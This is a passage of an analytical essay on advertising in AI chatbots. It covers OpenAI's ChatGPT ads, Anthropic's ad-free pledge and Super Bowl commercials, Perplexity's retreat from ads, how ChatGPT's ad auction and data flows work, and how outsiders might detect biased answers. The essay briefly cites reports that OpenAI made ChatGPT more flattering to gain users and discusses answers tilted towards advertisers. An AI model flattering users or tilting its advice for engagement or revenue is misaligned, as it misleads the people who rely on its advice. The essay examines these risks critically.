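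In 2024 Altman liked that advertisers had no influence on ChatGPT's answers. He still held that view in October 2025, when he said that trust in ChatGPT "would fall precipitously" if OpenAI gave users anything but its best answer. Answer independence turns this idea into a rule. But Altman gave up his belief that subscriptions and other fees would be enough, along with his broader objection to making users the product. OpenAI's January mock-up of a trip to Santa Fe, with an ad for holiday cottages, was quite close to the future he had called dystopian. The main difference was that the suggestion came in a labelled box instead of in ChatGPT's own words.

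### The alternatives

OpenAI could have raised subscription prices. If 5% of 800 million users paid, it had about 40 million subscribers, and charging each an extra $4 a month would bring in roughly $1.9 billion a year if nobody cancelled. This is in the same range as the "low billions" OpenAI expected to earn from ads in 2026, according to the Financial Times report cited by Goldman. The increase would not have affected free users, so the access argument is not an objection to it.

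However, raising prices would lead some subscribers to cancel, particularly when good free chatbots are available, and OpenAI can do it only so many times. Thompson argued that ads avoid this problem because the advertiser pays, so people use the product more. OpenAI also had reason to keep trying to sell subscriptions, since Altman thought ChatGPT had shown that people were more willing to pay than many assumed. He also said that no ad model could support the cost of people using Sora, OpenAI's video app, to make funny clips for three friends, and that some users would have to pay for what they generated.

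Tighter limits on free use would have saved money immediately and pushed some heavy users to subscribe. But they would have reduced the access that OpenAI said it wanted to protect, and might have sent people to competitors. OpenAI could also have lost future customers. It later reported that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and it described free access as a way for people to discover where AI is useful. That supports a generous free plan, although the figure doesn't show how many free users went on to pay. OpenAI eventually used tighter limits too, for people on the Free plan who chose to turn off ads.

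In March 2025, Altman preferred a commission on purchases. OpenAI would never take money to change where a product appeared, but it might charge a fee of about 2% when someone bought a product they had found through ChatGPT's research tool. By October, he and Thompson agreed that this seemed like a "clear win". OpenAI would earn money only when a user found something worth buying.

A commission is not obviously safer than an ad, though. A 2% fee is $6 on a $300 mattress and $24 on a $1,200 one, so OpenAI would earn more if ChatGPT recommended the expensive mattress. It would also earn nothing from a shop that didn't take part. Thompson suggested in October that when ten retailers sold the same product, ChatGPT could give priority to those using OpenAI's checkout. That might not harm the buyer if the price and service were identical, but it would let OpenAI's income affect the order of the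 results. An ad in a separate box at least keeps the payment away from the recommendation. OpenAI would also earn no commission on the many chats that don't end in a purchase, and Friar's post listed commerce alongside advertising, not in place of it.

OpenAI's last alternative was to raise more money from investors, which would have required no change to ChatGPT. It was in a good position to do so, with a valuation of $500 billion in January 2026, according to Goldman, and $852 billion by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026). But investors expect the company to earn the money back eventually. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was under growing pressure to justify its valuation before an expected stock market listing, and Altman had told Thompson that he expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for its huge infrastructure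 deals. More investment could have let OpenAI go another year or two without ads, which would have answered Hassabis's objection about timing, but it would not have been a permanent way to pay for free users.

Of these options, higher prices and more investment fit best with Hassabis's concern for trust, and OpenAI could probably have relied on them for longer. The best argument for ads is that neither option provided income that would grow with the number of users who never pay, though this argument is stronger over ten years than over a single year.

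### The charge of haste

OpenAI's best reply to the charge that it moved too early is that an ad business takes a long time to build, and OpenAI was starting with almost nothing. Google already had advertisers, sales staff, and systems for pricing ads and measuring their results, all of which it could adapt if it decided to put ads in the Gemini app. OpenAI had to build all of this and learn which ads people would tolerate in a chatbot. If it had waited until it badly needed the money, it would have had to do this quickly and with a very large audience, when it could least afford to lose revenue by withdrawing a format that users disliked.

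OpenAI's first ad test, in February 2026, was small enough that the company could still change the design or stop without losing much revenue. OpenAI lacked many advertising tools and partners at the start. It did not open Ads Manager, its self-service tool for smaller advertisers, until May. By August, it had added ways to bid for sales as well as clicks and had signed up more than 50 technology and measurement partners.

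Some observers thought OpenAI was late. Thompson had told Altman ten months before the announcement that advertising was "super obvious and you're already late". The venture capital firm a16z has a rule of thumb that a consumer app should have at least 10 million weekly users before it introduces ads, and ChatGPT had about 80 times that many. PPC Land described the January announcement as coming after months of delay. These are business judgements, however, and Hassabis was talking about whether anyone knew how to put ads in an assistant without damaging trust. An app can have a large audience for advertisers before anyone has solved that problem.

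The reply justifies starting a small test better than it justifies the expansion that followed. On 26 March, just over six weeks after the test began, OpenAI said it would expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It reported no impact on its measures of consumer trust but did not publish the measures in that update. By the end of August it was selling ads in more than 40 countries. Six weeks is long enough to learn whether people dismiss an ad, but probably too short to learn whether they gradually rely on ChatGPT less for advice.

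## The case for an assistant with no ads

On 4 February 2026, two weeks after Hassabis spoke at Davos, Anthropic went further than he had and promised to keep all ads out of its assistant, Claude. OpenAI began its test five days later. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out answers influenced by advertisers, product placements the user did not ask for, and sponsored links next to a conversation, so it excludes even the labelled, separate ads that OpenAI was about to try.

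Anthropic did not object to advertising elsewhere. It had run ad campaigns itself, and it said ads kept services such as email and social media free.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic begins its argument by contrasting assistants with search engines and social media, where users expect a mixture of paid and unpaid material and sort through it as they go. Conversations with an assistant are open-ended, and people reveal more in them than in a search query. When Anthropic analysed conversations with Claude, it found that "an appreciable portion" were sensitive or deeply personal, though it gave no figure. Many others involved programming or difficult problems, where an ad would be out of place. This part of Anthropic's reasoning is close to what Hassabis told Fried about the difference between search and an assistant.

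Anthropic then argued that users would struggle to tell a helpful suggestion from a paid one. Its example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes, such as stress, habits or the bedroom itself. An assistant that depends on ads also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. If it suggests a new mattress, that may be good advice, but the user can't tell whether the suggestion was meant to help or to make a sale.

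That example is about ads that affect the answer, which OpenAI had promised not to sell. Anthropic's argument against ads in a separate box was about engagement. Showing ads gives a company a reason to increase how long people spend with its assistant and how often they return, but the most useful conversation may be a short one. A sleepless user who gets a good answer in two minutes and goes to bed will see fewer ads than one who keeps chatting until one in the morning.

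OpenAI had anticipated this objection with its promise not to optimise for time spent. Doing without ads weakens the incentive to encourage longer use but doesn't remove it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and metered usage. Anthropic therefore earns more when its metered customers use its models more, although those customers see a bill and can cut back, whereas someone watching ads never gets one. A subscriber on a flat fee costs Anthropic more by chatting longer, but one who rarely opens Claude will probably cancel.

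Anthropic also argued that a system built around ads could have unpredictable results, because researchers are still learning how models turn the goals developers set into particular behaviours. Ads that users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but Anthropic thought advertising incentives tend to grow once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

That last claim has some history behind it. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) pointed out, more than a year before OpenAI's announcement, that search results, Facebook and Instagram had all once been free of ads. But this history is awkward for Anthropic too, since an ad-free product may just be one whose owner hasn't introduced ads yet.

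### What the pledge allows

Claude can still help people shop. Anthropic said it was particularly interested in having Claude handle a purchase or booking from start to finish, and it planned more features for finding and comparing products. Its rule is that users, never advertisers, should initiate any dealings with another company. A mattress company, for example, can't pay to have Claude bring up mattresses with someone who hasn't asked about them.

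The rule doesn't settle whether Anthropic may take a share of the sale. The post never mentions commissions, such as the 2% fee Altman once favoured, and these would bring back a conflict of interest. Anthropic expressed a hope more than a commitment when it wrote that Claude's only incentive "today" was to give a helpful answer and that it would "like to preserve that".

Anthropic also left itself room to change its mind about ads. It said that if it needed to revisit its approach, it would be "transparent about our reasons for doing so", but it did not promise users advance notice or a plan that would stay ad-free. OpenAI had gone further on this one point by promising always to offer a way to avoid ads.

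Anthropic had not changed its position by the autumn. It filed for a stock market listing on 26 October, and Rijo found no ad-supported plan or sponsored answers in the filing. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggested in November that the listing and the company's large financial commitments could test that position. Those commitments include at least $269 billion for computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. However, Anthropic held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it was under little pressure to look for advertisers.

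### The Super Bowl campaign

Anthropic released four commercials on the day of the pledge and planned to show two that Sunday during the Super Bowl. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* gives their titles as "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation", and their tagline as "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) describes one in which a man talks to an AI therapist about his trouble communicating with his mother. The therapist gives some bland advice, then pitches a paid dating app for meeting older women.

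Altman replied on X the same day. He wrote that the commercials had made him laugh, but he called them "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI's most important principle for ads ruled out exactly what they showed. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* quotes his explanation: "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that." He also accused Anthropic of using a deceptive ad to criticise deceptive ads that did not exist.

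Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reports that he also called the company "authoritarian" and that OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." Neither remark answers Anthropic's argument about ads.

Altman was right about the ad format. The therapist in the commercial delivers the pitch as part of its advice, which makes it a sponsored answer, while OpenAI had announced labelled ads below the answer. OpenAI had also said it would not show ads near mental health topics, so a conversation like this one should not have carried an ad.

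The commercials were more accurate about how OpenAI would choose its ads. According to *Sam Altman got exceptionally testy over Claude Super Bowl ads*, they mainly alleged that ads would be specific to the conversation, and OpenAI had said so in January.

The campaign gave a misleading picture of OpenAI's plan. It works better as a prediction of where ads might lead, but Anthropic made that prediction much more carefully in its blog post. The post conceded that not all ads in assistants are equivalent. Ten months later, the prediction had not come true. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) found that ChatGPT's ads were still in a labelled box below the answer.

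Altman's assurance that users would reject such ads applies only to what they would notice, so OpenAI has less reason to avoid a slight bias in ChatGPT's recommendations than an obvious one.

### Whether ad-free means for the rich

Altman also complained about access. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", whereas OpenAI also felt it had to reach billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions. He added that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the United States, which gave OpenAI a "differently-shaped problem".

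Claude also has a free version without ads. Anthropic said it was investing in smaller models to keep that version good, and that it might introduce cheaper subscriptions and regional pricing. It had also brought AI tools and training to educators in more than 60 countries. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, so rich individuals do not provide most of its income.

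But Altman had a point about scale. MediaPost cites a forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT. Anthropic has far fewer free users to support, so its example doesn't prove that OpenAI could have supported its own without ads. Its smaller audience also means that its pledge gave up less ad revenue than the same pledge would have at OpenAI.

Still, Anthropic's accounts show how much a company can earn from sources other than ads. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, more than eleven times what OpenAI's ads would bring in over a year at the rate OpenAI announced in August. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, the only profitable one in the results it disclosed. OpenAI also sells to businesses, and similar growth could in principle pay for a lot of free use.

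### Perplexity's retreat

Anthropic had never sold ads, so it was predicting their effects. Perplexity, an AI search company, began showing ads in 2024, as paid answers beneath its chatbot's own responses, and started phasing them out in late 2025. Hart reports in *Perplexity ditches ai ads* that the company's executives discussed the decision at a roundtable in February 2026 and said they were not exploring new ad deals.

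Perplexity's executives said they dropped ads because of trust. "A user needs to believe this is the best possible answer", said one quoted in PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform*. The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"* reports an executive's claim that ads had made users start to question every answer. If so, putting the paid material below the response did not prevent suspicion of the response itself, which would be a bad sign for OpenAI's format.

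However, Perplexity's ads had also struggled as a business. EMARKETER reports that the advertising chief Perplexity hired in late 2024 left within nine months, and that the company stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025 while it was having difficulty making money from AI search. Most of its revenue came from subscriptions, which cost $20 to $200 a month. Perplexity therefore lost little by dropping ads, and a reputation for accuracy could help it sell subscriptions.

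Users' distrust may have contributed to the weak sales, but so may Perplexity's size. It claimed just over 100 million users, far fewer than ChatGPT, and large advertisers may not have thought an audience that small was worth the effort of a new format. Perplexity's retreat from ads gives some support to Hassabis's worry about trust, but the evidence is an executive's explanation after the fact rather than a measurement of users' trust.

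### Critics outside the companies

Zoë Hitzig had less to gain from criticising ads in chatbots than Anthropic and Perplexity did. She had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, where she helped shape how the company built and priced its models, and resigned on 9 February, the day the ad test began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) gives the title of her New York Times essay as "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

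Hitzig did not think ads were unethical and accepted that they could help pay for access. In her essay, as republished by DT Next, she wrote that ChatGPT's users had created an unprecedented "archive of human candor", partly because they believed they were talking to something with no hidden agenda. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles, but she worried about later versions because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

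She compared this with Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. Facebook later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, found that privacy changes marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. The example shows that pressure from advertising can weaken a company's promises, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's promises will weaken.

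Hitzig also cited reports that OpenAI was already trying to gain more daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. If those reports are right, the problem predates the ads. That supports her doubts about OpenAI's restraint, but it also suggests that an ad-free company seeking growth could make the same mistake.

She rejected the choice between ads and an assistant only for people who can pay, and proposed three other arrangements:

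- Businesses that use AI for work employees once did could pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. US phone companies already pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas.
- OpenAI could keep ads but give binding power over the use of conversations to a board of independent experts and users' representatives.
- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with its members' health records.

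Of these, the surcharge is closest to how Anthropic already pays for Claude's free users, but if only one company adopted it, that company might lose business customers to cheaper competitors. The board would address the main weakness of OpenAI's principles, which is that OpenAI alone interprets and enforces them. Hitzig's closest example was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation, and she admitted that critics had questioned its effectiveness. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* judged her warning valid but doubted anyone was hearing it.

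The security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist co-author were more pessimistic about the whole industry. In Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), they argued that a chatbot can influence people more subtly than a page of search results because it responds to their particular questions and concerns. They compared the difference to that between reading a textbook and talking with its author. A traveller, for example, might not know whether a hotel had paid for an AI agent's recommendation.

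OpenAI would reply that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it labels them. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that labels do little for ordinary users, because they cannot check whether the answer above the ad is biased.

Claude's users can't check this either. Having no ads removes one motive for bias, but a company can still favour its own products or its owners' opinions. Schneier and his co-author considered today's AI untrustworthy, with or without ads, because of the priorities of the companies that control it. They wanted governments to require disclosure of paid endorsements, strengthen people's rights over their data, and fund public AI models. They also doubted whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could sustain profitable businesses on subscriptions.

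### Where Anthropic and Hassabis differ

Anthropic and Hassabis both worried about how much people confide in an assistant and whose interests its advice would serve. They disagreed about whether a good enough design could solve the problem. Hassabis thought ads in an assistant could be "done right" but doubted anyone yet knew how.

Most of Hassabis's objection would no longer apply if outside auditors confirmed that ads never affected ChatGPT's answers and several years of use had not reduced people's trust. Google could then add similar ads to the Gemini app without contradicting him. Anthropic would still have a reason to refuse, because even ads kept fully separate from the answers reward a company for keeping people in the conversation, and Anthropic expects that incentive to weaken the company's rules over time.

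However, Anthropic applied this principle only to its own product and accepted that other companies might reasonably reach different conclusions. Its argument that researchers understand little about models' behaviour could also weaken as they learn more. Anthropic said that Claude "will remain ad-free" and promised to explain why if that changed, while Hassabis said only that Google had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app.

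## How ChatGPT selects ads, and whether answers stay separate

Hassabis, Anthropic and OpenAI all agreed that advertisers should not shape an assistant's advice. OpenAI promised to keep ChatGPT's answers independent. Whether it can keep that promise depends partly on how it built the system that picks the ads. OpenAI described this system on its *Engineering* blog on 21 October 2026, eight months after the ad test began, in a post titled "How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the steps.

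### From a conversation to an ad

Suppose someone on the Free plan has been asking ChatGPT how to furnish a guest room, and now writes that her mother has trouble getting out of low beds. While ChatGPT generates an answer, a separate system searches for an ad.

That system first turns the conversation into search queries, perhaps "high bed frame for guest room", and into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the following example uses two. If the conversation's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), an ad for bed frames might be at (0.8, 0.2) and an ad for running shoes at (0.1, 0.9). The conversation is about 0.14 from the bed ad and about 1.13 from the shoe ad, so the bed ad is a possible match even if it shares no words with what the user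 wrote.

OpenAI uses an approximate nearest-neighbour index because measuring the distance to every ad would take too long if there were many of them. The index groups the ads in advance so that the system has to search only the most promising groups. This is much faster, but it will occasionally miss the closest ad.

Next, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the chat and proposes candidate ads. It can take account of details that a distance between two lists of numbers may not capture, such as that the user bought a mattress last week and now needs only the frame. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes this model as an "orchestrator" that interprets what a user wants over several messages and runs the auctions. According to EconoTimes, however, an auction tool sets the placement and price, not the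 model. Both descriptions could be true if the model calls the tool and the tool does the calculations.

The candidates also go through checks for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters apply the advertisers' targeting and OpenAI's policies, spread each advertiser's budget over time and remove duplicates. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display. If an ad passes, a different model writes a neutral introduction to it, and ChatGPT shows the ad in a labelled box below the answer.

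Advertisers can influence the matching, but they cannot choose a particular conversation. They can give OpenAI "context hints" describing the topics or conversations where their product may be relevant, though OpenAI warns on its help page that these do not guarantee that an ad will appear. Some advertisers can also list phrases they want to avoid. In November, OpenAI signed deals with two advertising technology companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to fill unused ad space. Their software lets advertisers set budgets and place bids, but OpenAI's system still controls the ads, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

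Advertisers don't fully control their ads. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now rewrite headlines, resize images, translate text and change which page an ad links to, to make the ad more relevant.

OpenAI promised relevant ads in January, but the matching has not always worked well. A technical analysis that AI Beat (2026) summarised in April found ads that fitted the topic of the conversation. But in August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) described ads that appeared beside unrelated subjects. These ads drew a reasonable number of clicks, and problems appeared only after users clicked.

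### Which parts are separate

Every step of ad selection runs separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's answer. EconoTimes reports that the ad system has its own services, models and code, so a slowdown or failure there does not delay the reply.

The ad system and the answer model both use the conversation, which the ad system needs to find a matching ad. The analysis in AI Beat of what a browser receives from ChatGPT found that, in the spring, ads also arrived in the same stream as the answer, between pieces of its text. The answer model did not necessarily write or see the ads, because a server can combine the output of two programs before sending it.

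Separation in OpenAI's sense therefore runs in one direction. The conversation affects the ad, and the ad is not supposed to affect the answer.

### How an auction works

OpenAI says it selects ads through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Advertisers set the most they will pay per thousand views or per click, and OpenAI recommends that those paying per click start with a maximum of $3 to $5.

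The highest bid per click does not necessarily win, because an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing. In this example, with invented numbers, two companies want to reach the person furnishing the guest room:

| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Predicted click rate | Value per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raised bed frames | $4.00 | 1% | $40 |
| B, discount bedding | $2.50 | 2% | $50 |

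If ChatGPT showed A's ad a thousand times, about ten people would click, which at $4 a click is worth $40. B's ad would get about twenty clicks at $2.50 each, worth $50, so B wins despite bidding less.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. B has to match A's $40 per thousand showings, so with twenty clicks it pays $2.00 a click instead of its maximum of $2.50. When there is one ad space, this rule lets a company safely bid what a click is worth to it, since bidding less won't lower its price and may lose it the space.

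The relevance weighting could change the result. Suppose the system gives A a relevance score of 1 and B a score of 0.7, because discount bedding would do little to help someone who can't get out of a low bed. B's $50 becomes $35, so A wins. A has to match that $35 with ten clicks, so it pays $3.50 per click. OpenAI's help page gives no formula, so this example uses a textbook auction. OpenAI may already count the predicted click rate as part of relevance.

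Here, choosing the more relevant ad earns OpenAI $35 per thousand showings instead of $40. OpenAI promised in January to put users' trust ahead of revenue, and giving more weight to relevance is one way that keeping this promise could cost it money. Users and advertisers can't see how much weight relevance gets or tell when it changes.

Even if the auction weights relevance heavily, it only ranks ads against each other. If the best bed frame for the user's mother comes from a small workshop that doesn't advertise, the auction can't select it, and the user has to rely on ChatGPT to mention it in the answer.

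### What information OpenAI uses

Zoltan compared OpenAI's help pages and privacy policy in December 2026. What OpenAI can use to choose an ad depends on the user's settings and location:

| Information | Personalisation on | Personalisation off | EU, rest of the EEA, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and saved memories | Yes, unless the user excludes them | No | No |
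| Reactions to earlier ads | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI says personalised ads are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), which suggests that it may introduce them there later. It does not list the UK among these exclusions.

OpenAI turns ad personalisation on by default where it offers it, so people who never open the settings get ads that can draw on their past conversations.

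Users can also keep personalisation on but exclude past chats and memories. Zoltan found that OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove deleted ad data from its servers.

European users therefore get ads fairly close to search ads. Most other users get ads closer to the kind that worried Hassabis, unless they change a setting.

### Where ads should not appear

OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, and out of Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations users don't want to save. In October, it said its safeguards also help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

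To keep ads away from people under 18, OpenAI has to estimate users' ages. Zoltan lists some of the signals it uses, including how old the account is, how the person uses it and what topics come up. These estimates will sometimes be wrong, and are likely to be least reliable for new accounts with few conversations.

The rule is harder to apply to people who aren't logged in. In January, OpenAI planned to show ads only to logged-in adults, but MediaPost's *Will ChatGPT Develop Its Own Media-Buying Price Model?* reports that it later began showing them to logged-out users too. OpenAI can still look for clues to a logged-out user's age in what they write, but it has no stated age and little or no history. A 14-year-old who uses a family computer to ask about trainers may look much like an adult.

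### What advertisers learn

OpenAI gives advertisers total figures for an ad's views, clicks, cost and "conversions", meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted that followed the ad. Advertisers cannot read users' chats, except for messages that users send them through their ads.

That exception could become more important. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which lets users who click an ad start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the business. People who are used to confiding in ChatGPT may tell a bed company's agent about a parent's bad hips without thinking much about who sponsors it.

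An advertiser can also learn something about a chat without receiving any of it. OpenAI lets advertisers give each group of ads its own context hints and add tracking codes to the links. A bed company could aim one group of ads at conversations about ageing parents and another at conversations about student flats, with a different code for each. When someone clicks, the company can use the code to identify the group and guess roughly what the person was discussing, though the hints are loose and the guess will sometimes be wrong. If the person then buys a bed, the company also has their name and address.

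In late October, the ad-buying platform StackAdapt began offering to "retarget" people who had seen an ad in ChatGPT by showing them more ads on streaming television and websites. *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's statement that advertisers get only aggregate data. Aggregate data, such as a total of 10,000 views, doesn't identify anyone, so retargeting needs some way to link a view to a person, household or device. Rijo found no explanation of how or where this happens. The retargeting may rely on people who clicked through to the advertiser's website, which would require no personal data from OpenAI, but those people would be only a small share of the ad's viewers.

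### What OpenAI learns from advertisers

OpenAI also gets data from advertisers, who can put its pixel on their websites or send sales records directly from their own computers through a tool called the Conversions API. According to OpenAI's US privacy policy, as quoted by Zoltan, the company receives "information about purchases you make from these advertisers".

This helps an advertiser work out whether its ads led to sales. OpenAI's job listing *Software Engineer Ads Conversion Measurement* also describes feeding conversion data back into the ranking, bidding and targeting of ads. If people who discuss guest rooms often go on to buy bed frames, the system can learn to show them more ads for bed frames.

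The pixel can also send OpenAI the kind of information that it keeps away from its ads inside ChatGPT. Zoltan's website, PrivacyAffairs, tested US telehealth sites in 2026 and found that the pixel had sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. The telehealth company had chosen to install the pixel, and the test doesn't show that OpenAI used the information to target anyone. But OpenAI's rule against ads near health conversations doesn't prevent this, because the data comes from another company's website.

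OpenAI also shares "limited information with select marketing partners", according to the same policy. A spokesperson told the trade magazine Adweek that this can include cookie or device identifiers but not conversations. The policy states that OpenAI does not "sell" personal data. Zoltan explains that the quotation marks refer to a legal definition of the word, and that sharing data for ads on other sites is a separate category, which some US state laws let people refuse.

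In May 2026, researchers mostly based at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, ran experiments in Spain to test what nine chatbots send to outside companies. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the experiments. The team gave each chatbot health-related prompts and recorded traffic from all nine websites and eight Android apps. They also varied whether the user had paid, had shared the conversation, and had accepted or rejected cookies.

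All nine contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the websites and three of the apps passed on conversation links, automatically generated titles, prompts or screenshots, often with something that identified the user. A title such as "Hip pain and low beds" can reveal a good deal without the rest of the chat. Even after cookies were rejected, 80.8% of the outside services stayed active.

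This is a problem with chatbots more than with chatbot ads. The nine chatbots studied included Claude, which has no ads, and ChatGPT did not carry ads in Spain until August. Companies use trackers to measure their own marketing and find faults in their products, as well as to sell advertising. The study does show that a promise to keep chats private from advertisers is narrower than a promise to keep them private from everyone.

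### Direct and indirect influence

Ads could influence ChatGPT's answers directly or indirectly. Direct influence means that an ad or an advertiser's payment changes the text of an answer, as when ChatGPT recommends a company's bed frame because the company paid. The influence is indirect if no particular ad affects the answer, but OpenAI trains or designs ChatGPT in ways that make its conversations better for advertising. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights saw this risk in training.

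In December 2025, before the launch, The Information reported that OpenAI was exploring several ad formats, including sponsored content inside answers, which would have let ads influence answers directly. Growl's *ChatGPT ads are coming* relays the report's example, in which someone asks about mascara and the response mentions the beauty retailer Sephora. Other options included sidebar ads and sponsored links that appeared after the user had shown further interest. About three weeks after the report, OpenAI promised answer independence, which ruled out sponsored content inside answers.

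OpenAI's separate systems would prevent ads from directly influencing answers if they work as the company describes. A model that never receives the ads, the bids or a list of advertisers cannot favour those who have paid. This is stronger protection than instructing a model to ignore ads it receives, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions.

Keeping the systems separate does not prevent advertising from indirectly influencing answers through OpenAI's decisions about how to train ChatGPT and which version to release. The answer model could have no connection to the ad system and still behave in ways that suit advertisers. For instance, it might end more of its answers by offering to compare products. If a user accepts, the ad system can match ads to a conversation with much clearer commercial intent.

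OpenAI's technical account and help pages contain no evidence that it trains ChatGPT this way, and the company says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. The conversion data in the job listing feeds the ad system, and the listing does not mention training the answer model. But another OpenAI listing, *Software Engineer Ad Formats*, was for an engineer who would work closely with the product, design and research teams on ads that "feel native to the core ChatGPT experience". Such cooperation is normal in product design, but it gives ad staff a say in what ChatGPT should be like.

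### Formats that test the boundary

The independence of answers from ads was easiest to understand when ChatGPT had one kind of each. OpenAI has since added formats that make the boundary between them less clear.

In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (5 October 2026), OpenAI announced ads with large pictures, which would first appear while ChatGPT was generating an image for the user. OpenAI said it would label the ads and keep them separate from the generated image. But someone who asks for a picture of a guest room and sees a photograph of an attractive bedroom while they wait has to notice the label to know that the photograph is an ad.

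Sponsored Agents go further, because the whole conversation is commercial. OpenAI can reasonably say that the agent's replies are not ChatGPT's answers, and users have to click an ad to reach the agent. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise about ChatGPT's answers while sponsors supply more of the advice people get inside ChatGPT. NYU Stern's centre had predicted something like this, doubting that advertisers would be content with a labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in personalised conversation.

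This matters less if users remember who runs the agent. A shopper who knows that a bed company runs it can give its advice less weight, as they would a salesperson's.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can look for direct influence by comparing answers. A researcher could set up two groups of new Free-plan accounts, one with ads on and one with ads off, and ask both the same question about bed frames many times. If A's brand came up more often in the group with ads, that would be a warning sign. Comparing the Free plan with a paid plan would be less useful, because the two may use different models.

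ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a small effect would take a lot of data to find. Suppose A's brand normally appears in 20% of answers. If ads raised that to 40%, about 80 answers from each group would give a good chance of detecting it. If they raised it only to 22%, the researcher would need about 6,500 from each group. (Both figures assume an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.)

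A shift of two percentage points could still matter commercially. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If 1% of them asked for a product recommendation, the shift would change 240,000 recommendations a week, and hardly any of those users would notice.

This comparison could miss a payment that changed the answers for everyone, including people who see no ads. A researcher could look for that by tracking how often ChatGPT mentions a brand before and after it starts to advertise, though other events might also affect the number of mentions. The comparison would also miss indirect influence, because a model trained to encourage shopping would do so in both groups.

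Comparing ChatGPT's answers over time can show that the model changed, but seldom why. The marketing agency Seer Interactive made such a comparison in *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads*. It found that the way ChatGPT mentioned brands and cited sources had begun to shift on 1 December 2025, before OpenAI announced ads on 16 January, and called this a "smoking gun".

The evidence is much weaker than that. Altman issued his "code red" memo, which postponed the work on ads, on the same day. OpenAI could have changed how ChatGPT searches the web or chooses its sources for many reasons, and either change could alter which brands it mentions. The agency's data show that ChatGPT's treatment of brands can change without notice, but they don't connect the change to advertising.

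NYU Stern's centre argues that users would need access to OpenAI's training data or its fine-tuning (the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour) to find out whether OpenAI had tilted the answers towards certain products, and OpenAI does not give them that access. Zoltan concluded in December that nobody outside OpenAI can verify its claim that ads leave the answers unchanged, and advised readers to treat the claim as a promise, not a fact. That conclusion is slightly too strong for direct influence by ads, because a large enough comparison of answers could catch some violations, though it could not prove that there were none.

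### What auditors and regulators have examined

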